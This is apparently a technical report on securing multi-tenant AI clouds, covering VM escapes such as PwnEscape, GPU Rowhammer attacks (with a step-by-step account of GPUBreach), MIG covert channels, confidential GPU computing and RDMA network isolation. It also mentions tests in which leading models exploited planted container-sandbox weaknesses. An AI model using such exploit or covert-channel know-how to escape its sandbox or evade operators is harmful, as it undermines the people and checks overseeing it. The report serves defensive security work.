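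Even serious kernel flaws differ in the conditions an attacker needs to exploit them. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) explains that Dirty Frag required a system that let unprivileged users create certain network sockets or their own isolated user and network environments. The security company XBOW found another kernel flaw that required permission to administer the network. Operators can withhold such permissions, though many privileged containers have them.

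The evidence on slow patching is stronger. AWS published its Dirty Frag bulletin on 7 May. In a later bulletin on the same flaws, it promised patched versions of several container services between 19 and 26 May. Depthfirst said the latest Ubuntu release still lacked a fix for an escape the firm had made public in August. The year-old toolkits that Nanos and colleagues found show the same problem outside the kernel.

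*A virtual machine gives an attacker less code to attack.* Ed Woodruff, an engineer who makes videos as Low Level, told viewers that the Linux kernel has orders of magnitude more flaws than KVM, but also pointed out that one researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, had found four in KVM. Comparing the whole kernel with KVM is a poor guide, because a guest can also reach parts of the host's kernel outside KVM, and how much it can reach depends on the operator's settings. Two flaws from 2026 show how much this matters.

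### Januscape and nested virtualisation

Kim's best-known KVM flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), had been in the Linux kernel for about 16 years. It is in the code for *shadow* memory tables, which are copies of a guest's tables that KVM maintains in software. When KVM looked for an existing table to reuse, it compared the memory location but not the table's purpose. It could therefore pick the wrong table and keep using memory after the kernel had released it for something else.

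The exploit Kim published crashes the host and every virtual machine on it. He says a second, unpublished exploit gives root on the host. Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) reports that the attack requires root in the guest and nested virtualisation. Modern processors handle the second set of memory tables in hardware, so most standard deployments skip the old code. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* that nested virtualisation brings that code back into use.

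A cloud tenant normally has root in its own virtual machine, so whether this attack is possible depends on whether the operator has enabled nested virtualisation. Few training jobs need to start virtual machines inside a virtual machine, and an operator can usually switch the feature off. Kernel developers accepted a one-line fix on 19 June 2026, but some Debian releases were still vulnerable in early July.

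Zapscape, another KVM escape that uses a flaw in the shadow tables, also involves nested virtualisation, according to the security vendor GajShield. Kim's *ITScape* describes a KVM escape on Arm processors, which Januscape does not affect. An operator running KVM on NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processors would have to fix the Arm flaw as well.

### PwnEscape and the host's network code

In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered up to a million dollars in prizes to anyone who could break out of its sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and treats the microVM as the security boundary and the container as an additional layer.

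Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security firm pwn.ai, extracted data from the host. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported that Vercel's chief executive first announced the discovery as a flaw in KVM. Later details placed it in the Linux kernel's ordinary networking code, which processes guests' packets on the host. According to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, the flaw is named PwnEscape, has the identifier CVE-2026-99999 and dates back to a kernel version from 2008.

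A packet carries a *checksum*, a number that lets the recipient detect damage. Virtual machines often leave the host to calculate it and specify where in the packet to write it. The host's kernel checked the packet first and then wrote the checksum at the specified location, even when that was the part of the packet that records the header's length. This made the header appear longer than it was, so when the kernel copied the header, it also copied 32 bytes of the host's memory and sent them out, as Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* describes.

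Researchers demonstrated this leak on Vercel's production servers, despite both layers of isolation. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that they took full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines. Yibelo ran Firecracker there as root and without the jailer, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. With the jailer in place, an attacker who took over Firecracker would face further restrictions. None of these reports describes criminals using the flaw.

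On 8 October, kernel developers accepted a fix that stops the kernel from writing a checksum into the packet's header, and six days later they merged it into the main version of Linux. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, called the fix an additional safeguard and said a fuller check of the notes that guests attach to packets would follow. No change inside a guest can repair the flaw, so operators have to update and reboot their hosts. The German hosting company Netcup began doing so, while its competitor Hetzner installed a temporary filter. At the end of October, SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on their fixes.

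The Linux kernel's security team scored the flaw 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8 because they assumed an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. The difference matters little in a cloud where the tenant has root.

PwnEscape weakens the claim that a virtual machine exposes little to attack. On a KVM host, containers and virtual machines both depend on the Linux kernel. A virtual machine can reach much less of the kernel than a container can, but that part may include code nobody had considered part of the boundary.

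The way an AI cluster connects its virtual machines to the network can reduce their exposure. The flawed code handles packets from a virtual network card in software. A virtual machine with a physical network card passed through to it sends packets straight to the hardware, so they should not reach that code. Exposure can also differ between operators that use the same microVM software. Lambda and Vercel both use Firecracker, but AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected.

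The remaining claim, that *an attacker who escapes a container must still break the virtual machine*, is true of the toolkit attack, which exploited a program inside the virtual machine and gave no access to the host beneath. The extra layer helps most when an attacker cannot use one flaw to break both, and PwnEscape shows that some flaws bypass the inner layer. The strongest argument for virtual machines is therefore that they make an attacker find rarer flaws, and often a second one. Nanos and colleagues similarly class virtual machines on shared hardware as bad design when nothing else separates the tenants, but consider this less serious than relying on containers alone.

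### Has AI raised the rate of discovery?

Security firms say AI helps researchers find such flaws faster. Depthfirst claims that advances in AI have "completely dismantled" the industry's reliance on the Linux kernel as a boundary. XBOW says its automated system did most of the work of finding and exploiting a kernel flaw that human reviewers would have thought too weak to matter. Krell predicts that more flaws 10 to 15 years old will surface over the next 12 to 18 months, as automated tools reach code that nobody has reviewed since it was written.

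PwnEscape gives the most concrete figures. Pwn.ai says it found the flaw in three days, for less than $700 in model charges, with a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although people directed the search and confirmed the results. Adel Ka, who works on security at Perplexity AI, said he rediscovered it in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the prize notice, though his AI assistant needed a one-word hint, "VirtIO".

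Nanos and colleagues mostly did not find this change in the public record, though they had expected to. They counted published vulnerabilities per quarter in NVIDIA's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and saw no clear increase. The Linux kernel's count was on course for a monthly record in August 2026, but June's was close to the long-run median, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

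There were exceptions. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to find flaws, published significantly more vulnerabilities than a comparison group after the programme began, though members may also want to advertise their results. Counts for NVIDIA's and AMD's wider collections of AI software rose too, but people now use and change that software much more. SemiAnalysis ran many comparisons and warns that some would look significant by chance.

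The two sides measure different things. Pwn.ai's figures show that finding one serious flaw can be cheap, but not how many such flaws AI tools are finding overall. Published counts depend on how quickly people review reports and assign identifiers, so they can stay level while discovery speeds up. They also count a minor bug the same as a virtual machine escape. The firms reporting a sharp change sell AI security tools, so they, like SemiAnalysis, have a commercial interest in the question.

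Operators may care more about how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw once it is known. Nanos and colleagues built their cross-tenant attack in an afternoon. In controlled tests by Marchand and colleagues, leading models could identify and exploit known weaknesses that the researchers had planted in container sandboxes.

Faster discovery would also weaken *embargoes*, under which vendors tell selected operators about a flaw before publishing it. Nanos and colleagues advise AI clouds to join NVIDIA's embargo programme so they can prepare patches in advance. But they also quote Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, as saying that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", because others with the same tools will find them too. If he is right, early notice gives operators less of a head start, and they need to be able to move tenants off a host and reboot it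 within hours.

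## Dividing an accelerator between tenants, and shielding it from its host

Passing a whole GPU through to one virtual machine keeps other tenants off the chip, but many jobs do not need a whole chip. According to *LLMs in Cloud*, services that each get a whole GPU often run out of memory while the processors sit idle, or the reverse. An operator who wants to rent out the spare capacity has to let tenants share the GPU.

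### Four ways to share a GPU

A program on an NVIDIA GPU uses virtual addresses to refer to memory. *Page tables*, which the driver keeps in the GPU's memory, map these addresses to physical locations. The GPU holds recent translations in a *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB) and recently used data in caches. Each way of sharing a GPU separates some of these parts between tenants and leaves the others shared.

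With *time-slicing*, programs take turns using the whole chip. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) explains that only one program is active at a time and that the GPU clears the TLB at each switch. The waiting programs' data stays in the same physical memory, so only the page tables prevent the active program from accessing it. Switching takes time, and a small program leaves much of the chip idle during its turn.

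NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) runs several programs at once. Each program has its own address space, and the TLB labels every translation with the program it belongs to. Pavlidakis and colleagues found that when one program tried to access an illegal address, MPS shut down along with all the other programs it was serving. They conclude that MPS suits only programs that cooperate. They also describe MPS as a service for programs started by one user, but Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *GPUBreach* that operators of container clusters use it to run different users' programs side by side.

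*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides some high-end GPUs in hardware. Each partition gets its own compute units and part of the memory and main cache, and a crash in one does not affect the others. The operator has to choose partition sizes from a fixed set and reset the GPU to change them, so tenants often pay for capacity they do not use.

A *virtual GPU* (vGPU) gives each virtual machine its own driver and a fixed share of the GPU's memory. The virtual machines either take turns on the compute units or each get a MIG partition. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that NVIDIA does not offer vGPU on Arm-based servers. Tenants who share a GPU on those servers work in containers and depend on the host's driver.

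| Mode | Compute units | Memory | Caches and TLB | If one program crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | All of them, in turn | One pool, divided by page tables | Common, but the GPU clears the TLB between turns | The others continue |
| MPS | Common, at the same time | One pool, divided by page tables | Common caches, with labelled TLB entries | The others may stop |
| MIG | Separate | Separate, in fixed sizes | Separate main cache, but a common last-level TLB | The others continue |
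| Virtual GPU | In turn, or separate with MIG | Fixed share for each virtual machine | As for time-slicing or MIG | As for time-slicing or MIG |

Pavlidakis and colleagues built Guardian as a more flexible alternative to MIG. It rewrites each GPU program so that every memory access stays inside the tenant's range, and sends all GPU commands through one trusted program. This slowed Caffe and PyTorch, two common AI frameworks, by 9 percent on average. Programs sharing a GPU still finished sooner than with time-slicing because they could run at the same time. Guardian does not try to prevent denial of service or leaks through shared hardware.

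### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Time-slicing and MPS both rely on page tables to separate tenants, and researchers have learned to corrupt those tables with *Rowhammer*. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. Opening one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighboring rows and flip some of their bits. This lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

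Researchers found this fault in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which uses GDDR6 graphics memory. The attack produced only eight bit flips, but flips in the right places cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 percent.

In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported on three new attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that could take over the whole server. GPUBreach requires only an ordinary user account that can run GPU programs. Its inventors at the University of Toronto tested it on an A6000 with error correction switched off, and the attack proceeds as follows:

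1. The attacker hammers the memory to find bits that flip. The researchers found 34 in six banks, or sections, of the card's memory. Nine were in positions that suited the attack, and each of these took about three hours to find.
2. The attacker fills the GPU's memory until the driver has to place a new group of page tables on one of the weak spots. The driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, but it mixes them once the first reserved area is full. A short delay reveals when this happens, because the driver has to move other data to the server's main memory to make room.
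3. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows. A flipped bit in a page table makes one of the attacker's addresses point to a different place. The attacker repeats this step, two or three times on average, until that place is another page that the attacker owns.
4. The attacker gives up that page and induces the driver to put a page table there. The attacker can now edit its own page table and so reach any location in the GPU's memory.

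Once the attacker knew where the weak bits were, these steps took 17 seconds on average. Lin and colleagues used this access to steal secret keys from another user's encryption program and to copy the weights of a language model. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition and other models from as much as 80 percent to zero.

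The attack then moves from the GPU to the server. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can reach, was on during the tests. But the GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's data, and the driver used that data without validating it. By corrupting the data, the researchers triggered bugs in the driver, which runs inside the kernel, and gained root on the host.

GDDRHammer and GeForge reach main memory more directly, by changing page tables so that the GPU itself reads and writes the server's memory. This works only if the operator has switched the IOMMU off, a requirement that Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes as the main difference from GPUBreach. The two attacks corrupt different levels of the page tables. GDDRHammer also hammers the rows on both sides of its target and produces many more flips. *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the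 GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, reports tests of GDDRHammer on 25 cards with GDDR6 memory.

These attacks matter most where tenants share a GPU or a host kernel. A tenant with root in a virtual machine that has its own GPU gains much less from them, because it already controls the driver that GPUBreach attacks and no other tenant has data in that GPU's memory. It would still have to get past the IOMMU or the hypervisor to reach other tenants.

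### What error correction prevents

NVIDIA recommends *error-correcting code* (ECC) as the main defence. On these cards, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. With that byte, the GPU can repair one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

ECC stopped the attacks of 2025 and early 2026 because they rarely flipped two bits close together. But it slows a GDDR6 card by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out these cards with ECC off by default.

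Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this defence in *GPUThor*. Memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Attackers divert these refreshes by opening decoy rows as well. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoys about as often as the rows that did the damage, partly because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row. GPUThor splits the requests among separate groups of threads, and the GPU does not merge requests from different groups. Lin, Qu and colleagues also found that the chips make these protective refreshes far less often than earlier researchers had assumed, so the attack can open the damaging rows many times in between.

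With ECC off, the four card models tested had between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer. These included 387 cases of two flips in one protected block and two cases of three.

With ECC switched on in an A6000, the attack caused an error about once an hour that the GPU could detect but not repair. Such an error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. The GPU also permanently retires the damaged row. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 on the whole card, the GPU reports itself as defective, so a persistent tenant might be able to wear out an operator's cards.

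The researchers also showed that a user can gain higher privileges even when ECC is on. Triple bit flips can go undetected, and after a double flip the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which can use the corrupted page table in the meantime. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026 and delayed publication until 25 August at NVIDIA's request.

All these results come from workstation cards with GDDR6. The large training clusters described earlier use data-centre GPUs with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. GDDRHammer and GeForge report that their attacks do not currently work on two such GPUs, the A100 and H100. Both papers suggest that error correction inside the memory chips probably hides single flips, and warn that better hammering patterns might defeat it. GPUThor makes that warning more credible,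 since it defeated ECC on GDDR6 within months. NVIDIA's security notice also suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable, including Hopper and Blackwell, which many training clusters use.

An operator who shares GDDR6 cards between untrusted tenants should not rely on ECC. Giving each tenant a whole card and enabling the IOMMU removes most of what an attacker could gain.

### Leaks between MIG partitions

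MIG is designed to isolate tenants more strongly than time-slicing or MPS, and attacks on it have so far revealed a neighbouring tenant's activity but not the contents of its memory. Researchers call such a leak a *side channel* when an attacker uses it to spy on a victim, and a *covert channel* when two cooperating programs use it to pass messages across a boundary that should keep them apart.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier attacks on NVIDIA GPUs. One comes from *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which showed that MIG does not divide the last-level TLB. One partition's memory accesses can push out another's stored translations and measurably slow the other partition, an effect the researchers used to build a covert channel. Another attack, from 2024, spies through the GPU's caches. Gu and colleagues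 caution that attacks of this kind usually require the attacker and victim to share an environment with direct access to the GPU.

PAGE404, from October 2026, affects NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre product that joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU with HBM. The GPU can work directly on data in the processor's memory, and 256 counters record how often it uses each 2-megabyte region there. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the busy page into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that MIG does not divide these counters between partitions. Containers in different partitions also wait for the same driver to move their pages.

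To receive a message through the counters, a program accesses one of its pages almost 256 times and pauses. The sender, in the other partition, sends a 0 by doing nothing or a 1 by using enough memory to take over the receiver's counter. The receiver then makes the last few accesses and checks whether the driver has moved the page. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5 percent error rate. A similar channel that used delays in the driver carried 8,100 bits per second.

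At the higher speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take a fraction of a second to send, and a 16-gigabyte model nearly six months. The sender must also already be running inside the victim's partition, for instance as part of a poisoned software package.

A tenant can spy on a neighbour without an accomplice, but learns less this way. By watching the counters, the researchers could identify with 94 percent accuracy which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running, as long as the program used the processor's memory. From delays in the driver, they could identify which language model a neighbour was running with around 90 percent accuracy or more, and estimate the length of the text it was processing to within about five tokens (short pieces of text) on average. Some activity was visible even when the neighbour used only the processor.

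The attacker needs only a container with its own partition, not root access. The researchers used a modified driver to work out how the counters are organised, but the attacks work without it.

NVIDIA does not consider PAGE404 a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers object that the attack does not require tenants to share NVLink. They have the better argument on that point, since the leaks come from the counters and the driver. NVIDIA is right that the information is coarse, and a real neighbour could be running far more kinds of program than the few in these tests. Even so, a rival might pay to know which model a company runs and when its traffic rises.

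The table compares the main attacks. All of them start from an ordinary user's GPU program.

| Attack | Tested hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | Damages a neighbour's AI model |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | GDDR6 cards, IOMMU off | Read and change all the server's memory |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, GDDR6, ECC off, IOMMU on | Reads and changes all GPU memory, then gains root on the host |
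| GPUThor | RTX A6000, GDDR6, ECC on | Stops the GPU or gains higher privileges |
| PAGE404 | GH200, HBM, separate MIG partitions | Passes messages and identifies a neighbour's workload |

### Protecting a tenant from its host

None of the four sharing modes hides a tenant's data from the operator, who controls the hypervisor or the driver. *Confidential computing* is meant to hide it, using encryption and checks built into the chips, so that tenants don't have to trust whoever administers the machine.

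Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are server processor features that create a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation.

A GPU cannot compute on encrypted data, so it holds the tenant's data unencrypted in a protected region of its own memory and blocks the host from reading it. An operator could still tap the connection between processor and GPU, so when the system starts, the driver in the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. To send model weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a buffer that the host can see. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them inside the protected region.

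The tenant also needs proof that it is connected to a real GPU in this mode. *Attestation* provides this through a signed report on what the device is running. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. A program in the virtual machine uses NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that the key is genuine and checks with an NVIDIA service that the certificates haven't been revoked. The GPU then signs a report containing *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, of its firmware and settings. The program compares these hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved versions, and the tenant can refuse to send data if they differ.

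NVIDIA's design moves the tenant's trust from the operator to NVIDIA and the processor's maker. It covers attacks that a tenant with root on a bare-metal server cannot prevent, such as the operator using the BMC or installing altered GPU firmware. But it only works with a confidential virtual machine, so a tenant who wants this protection has to give up bare metal. It also does not guarantee availability.

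### What the 2025 study found

Much of NVIDIA's system is secret, so its claims are hard to check. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed how it works from patents, the public parts of the driver and experiments on H100 GPUs. They ran the experiments in a virtual machine with one GPU, on a server with AMD processors, and acted as an operator trying to spy on the virtual machine.

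Gu and colleagues first tried to read the GPU's *control registers*, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. About 8 percent of the registers returned a value in normal mode, compared with 1,042 out of roughly four million in confidential mode. They could not determine what these 1,042 do and asked NVIDIA why the registers remain visible.

They then examined six routes by which data and commands pass between the virtual machine and the GPU:

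- The driver encrypts its management commands to the GPU but not the labels around them. The host can see when the driver issues commands and could alter the labels to repeat, reorder or drop some of them.
- The time that some memory transfers take reveals roughly how large they are.
- When a program makes a memory error, the host can tell that one has occurred, though not what it was. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low.
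- Part of the system that moves pages between processor and GPU leaves its command queue unprotected. An attacker might redirect the GPU to false commands, but a check on signatures may stop it from carrying them out.
- The host can watch the GPU erase memory and could tamper with the signal that reports the work as finished.
- Gu and colleagues could not assess the route that carries CUDA programs and users' data, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed.

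The leaks the researchers confirmed expose activity and timing, and the system encrypts most large transfers. But there is a serious gap, because a tenant's model weights and training data take the route the researchers could not inspect, so tenants have to rely on NVIDIA's assurances about it.

The tests also provide little evidence about large training jobs. Confidential mode on the researchers' server did not yet support several GPUs at once. A job on 128 GPUs would also need protection for the links between the GPUs and for the back-end network. In the basic design, network cards are untrusted and cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory, so software must encrypt the data and copy it to a shared buffer before a network card can send it. RDMA is fast because it avoids such steps. NVIDIA and the processor makers have developed features for multiple GPUs and trusted devices, but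 Gu and colleagues could discuss them only in theory.

### The cost of confidential mode

The slowdown depends mainly on how much data crosses the encrypted connection. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured a case with heavy traffic, in which a single H100 served three language models of seven or eight billion parameters each, holding only one at a time and loading the others as needed.

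Normal mode completed 45 to 70 percent more requests in the same time, so confidential mode lost about a third of the throughput. Answers also arrived 20 to 30 percent sooner in normal mode. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the GPU met it for 70 percent of requests in normal mode and 50 percent in confidential mode. With a limit of 80 seconds, both modes exceeded 90 percent. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the extra time needed to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loads.

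A service that keeps one model on the GPU should lose much less performance. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the GPU itself slowed little and large models could run at nearly normal speed if the software transferred data while the GPU was computing. These figures don't establish how much training would slow down, since it moves data, checkpoints and intermediate results throughout the job.

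### Operators with physical access

Physical attacks are an important weak point for confidential computing because the operator it is meant to exclude owns the building. The design is meant to protect against someone tapping the connection to the GPU, but not against someone opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would be difficult and would probably destroy the GPU.

The server's processor is an easier target. Gu and colleagues list twelve recent papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. One of them, *BadRAM* (2025), describes an attack that tricks the processor into using two addresses for the same memory. An attacker who breaches the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the keys and has full authority to configure the GPU.

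In October 2025, after Gu and colleagues first published their study, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a home-made probe between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and used it to recover keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key can forge proof that a machine is protected, so a tenant could send its model to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that this also undermines the guarantee for NVIDIA's GPUs.

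The attack requires someone to open the server and install the probe. It is a realistic threat from a dishonest operator or a government that controls the site, but much less so from an intruder who has only broken into the operator's systems. Confidential computing still offers protection that ordinary virtual machines lack against that intruder or a curious administrator working remotely.

### A confidential tenant can still attack others

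Encryption keeps the host out of the tenant's virtual machine but doesn't restrict what the tenant sends from it. A confidential virtual machine can scan the network, flood a storage system or attack a neighbour like any other. The GPU's attestation report identifies the GPU's firmware and settings, but not the purpose of the program running on it.

The protection also makes a harmful tenant harder to catch. The operator cannot search the virtual machine's memory for malicious code and has to rely on network traffic and other signs visible from outside. Before connecting the machine to the network, the operator could require a signed report on the software it started with. But the report covers only what was running at startup, and an AI agent may write and run new code hours later.

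## Private networks when the tenant controls the machine

A tenant with root can delete any firewall rule in its own operating system, whether it runs in a confidential virtual machine or on bare metal. The operator therefore has to limit the tenant's traffic from a place the tenant does not control. An operator can enforce a network rule in the server's operating system, in its network card or in the switch it connects to.

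The choice also affects how finely the operator can separate tenants. A kernel can identify which container sent a packet, but a switch has access only to the packet's arrival port and labels, so it cannot distinguish two containers that share a card and a label.

| Where the rule sits | What it can tell apart | What a tenant with root on the server can do |
|---|---|---|
| Server's operating system | Users, containers and virtual machines | Change or remove the rule |
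| Network card | Containers and virtual machines, if each has its own permissions or virtual card | Use any function the card's firmware leaves open |
| Switch | Ports, and therefore whole servers or cards | Send false labels and identifiers, but not change the rule |

When tenants rent whole servers, the switch is the safest place to enforce network isolation. When tenants share a server, the network card, the hypervisor or the host's kernel has to enforce part of it, and the operator must keep root access to the host for itself. A DPU can also enforce front-end network rules from inside the server, provided the tenant cannot control it.

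### VLANs and VXLANs on the front-end network

The front-end network is normally Ethernet. A *virtual local area network* (VLAN) divides an Ethernet network by adding a 12-bit number to each packet, and switches deliver the packet only to ports assigned to that number. Twelve bits allow 4,094 usable networks, which is too few for a large cloud. VXLAN wraps the tenant's whole packet inside another one that carries a 24-bit number, which allows about 16.8 million private networks. The DGX SuperPOD blueprint uses VXLAN to keep users off the management network.

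Netris' *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells network automation, describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator gives each tenant a VXLAN number, a set of switch ports and a separate routing table. The first switch adds the tenant's number to each packet from the tenant's servers. The last switch on the route removes the number and delivers the packet only to a port assigned to the same tenant. Because the routing tables are separate, two tenants can use the same internal addresses without reaching each other.

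In this arrangement the tenant's server never writes the VXLAN number, so a tenant with root on that server can't control it. Some operators instead run the VXLAN software on the host, so that several tenants can share one server. A tenant who compromises the host's kernel can then change the number.

A tenant with root access can put any VLAN number on the packets it sends, so VLANs need an extra check. *Dynamic Network Perimeterization* (Walker, Khalsa and colleagues, 2025) explains how the switches in Slingshot, HPE's network for supercomputers, perform this check. The operator writes a policy for each outer port that lists the VLANs it accepts, says whether it accepts packets without a VLAN number, and names the VLAN those packets join. The switches apply these policies only after the operator also turns VLANs on for the whole network, so an operator who misses that step could have a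 correct policy for every port and still have no separation.

Walker and colleagues, who work at HPE, applied this to a system with more than 10,000 servers in two data centres. Outside collaborators with lower security clearance used their own servers, on their own VLAN. On the slower management network, the engineers added a firewall to every server's system image. It blocked all incoming connections except those from trusted machines and logged each blocked attempt. A host firewall is a useful second layer if users don't have root, and Walker and colleagues think users should not have it even on a single server. The firewall would not stop a bare-metal tenant, who has root and could disable it. Staff still assigned VLANs to switch ports by hand, which the paper lists as a gap.

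Some AI cloud providers had set up neither VLANs nor VXLANs on the front-end network, and Nanos and colleagues could see information about other tenants on those clouds. They consider it bad design to rely on firewalls instead of giving each tenant a private network. On one cluster they found no active host firewall either, and asked the provider what else blocked connections between the servers.

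A private network still needs some openings, because tenants share storage and other services. Netris recommends putting these services in a private network of their own and exchanging only selected address ranges with each tenant. Tenants can then reach the storage but not each other. The switch only controls which addresses a tenant can reach, so the storage system must control which files the tenant can open.

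### Why host controls miss RDMA traffic

On the back-end network, a firewall on the host fails even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose a program on one server wants to write to the memory of a program on another. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), a paper on attacks between containers that share a network card, distinguishes the operations that set up an RDMA connection from those that move data:

1. Each program asks for an *endpoint*, a set of queues for commands and results. The card's driver, which is part of the kernel, can refuse.
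2. The receiving program registers a region of its memory with the card and gets a *remote key* for it. It sends this key and the memory address to its partner.
3. The partner puts write commands directly into its own card's queue. The two cards then move the data, and neither kernel handles the packets. The receiving server's processor takes no part either.

A host firewall filters packets as they pass through the kernel's network code, and Kubernetes network policies apply to ordinary internet traffic. RDMA packets bypass both. An operator could therefore use both to block connections between two tenants, confirm the block with ordinary network tools, and still leave a path open between them over RDMA.

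RDMA's protections are weak against a hostile tenant. Anyone who has a valid remote key and the matching address can read or write the memory that key covers without further authentication, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025). A leaked key, or one that covers too much memory, could expose one tenant's data to another. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) reports that RoCE, the Ethernet version of RDMA, has no direct support for encryption, and cites earlier work that found its connections easy to hijack.

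Researchers have proposed encrypting RDMA traffic in the network card, but the operators of the following three networks rely mainly on stopping other tenants' packets from reaching the card.

### Oracle's Ethernet clusters

Oracle's first large GPU clusters used RoCE, partly because engineers have long experience of securing Ethernet. In these clusters, the switch port that connects a server to the back-end network stays closed until the server authenticates under 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network. Oracle's control plane tracks which cluster the server belongs to and configures the port for that cluster.

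The systems that authenticate servers and configure switches are not on the back-end network, an arrangement Oracle calls "out-of-band". A tenant therefore cannot reach them through that network, whatever its network cards send. Once the port is open, the switch keeps the tenant's packets inside the tenant's cluster. As a result, the design does not depend on software on the tenant's server.

This model depends on the control plane to assign each port to the right cluster, because the switch will enforce a wrong assignment too. Oracle reports that the model worked well as its clusters grew, but publishes no attempt to break the isolation.

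### Slingshot on Isambard-AI

Oracle's Ethernet design separates whole servers. Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer in Bristol, has tried the harder task of separating containers that may share a server and its network cards. It uses Slingshot, which identifies each private RDMA network by a 16-bit *virtual network identifier* (VNI).

Slingshot checks access to VNIs in the card's driver and, if the operator turns on a second check, in the switches. When a program asks for an endpoint, the driver looks for a *service*, an entry that lists who may use which VNIs. If a service covers the program, the driver creates the endpoint, and the card then labels every packet with the VNI. With the second check on, the switches verify that both the sending and receiving cards have access to that VNI.

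*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy et al., 2025) explains why the driver's check fails for containers. The driver identifies programs by their Linux user and group IDs. A tenant who is root inside a container can change its user ID at will, even without being root on the host, so it could pose as any user to the original driver and join that user's network. Modifying the driver to look up the real user on the host does not help in Kubernetes, which runs all its containers as the same host user.

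Their solution identifies a container by its *network namespace* instead, which is the kernel's record of the network devices and addresses available to the container. It is unrelated to the namespaces that divide a Kubernetes cluster. The kernel gives each network namespace a number that programs inside the container cannot change. When Kubernetes builds a container, a plugin reads this number, obtains a VNI for the job and creates a service that links the two. If no VNI is available, the container does not start.

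The driver checks permission only when it creates an endpoint, so a container left running after its job ends could keep sending under a VNI that now belongs to someone else. To prevent this, the system forces any such container to stop within 30 seconds of the job's end, and waits more than 30 seconds before reusing the VNI.

Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, report how they set this up on part of Isambard-AI. They wanted to offer a closed environment for sensitive research data and to host AI models for users such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

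They first confirmed that two containers with the same VNI could exchange messages, both on one server and across two servers. When they changed the VNI on one side, the messages stopped. They then gave a third container the service number and VNI of one of the others and tried to listen in. The driver refused to create an endpoint because the request came from the wrong network namespace.

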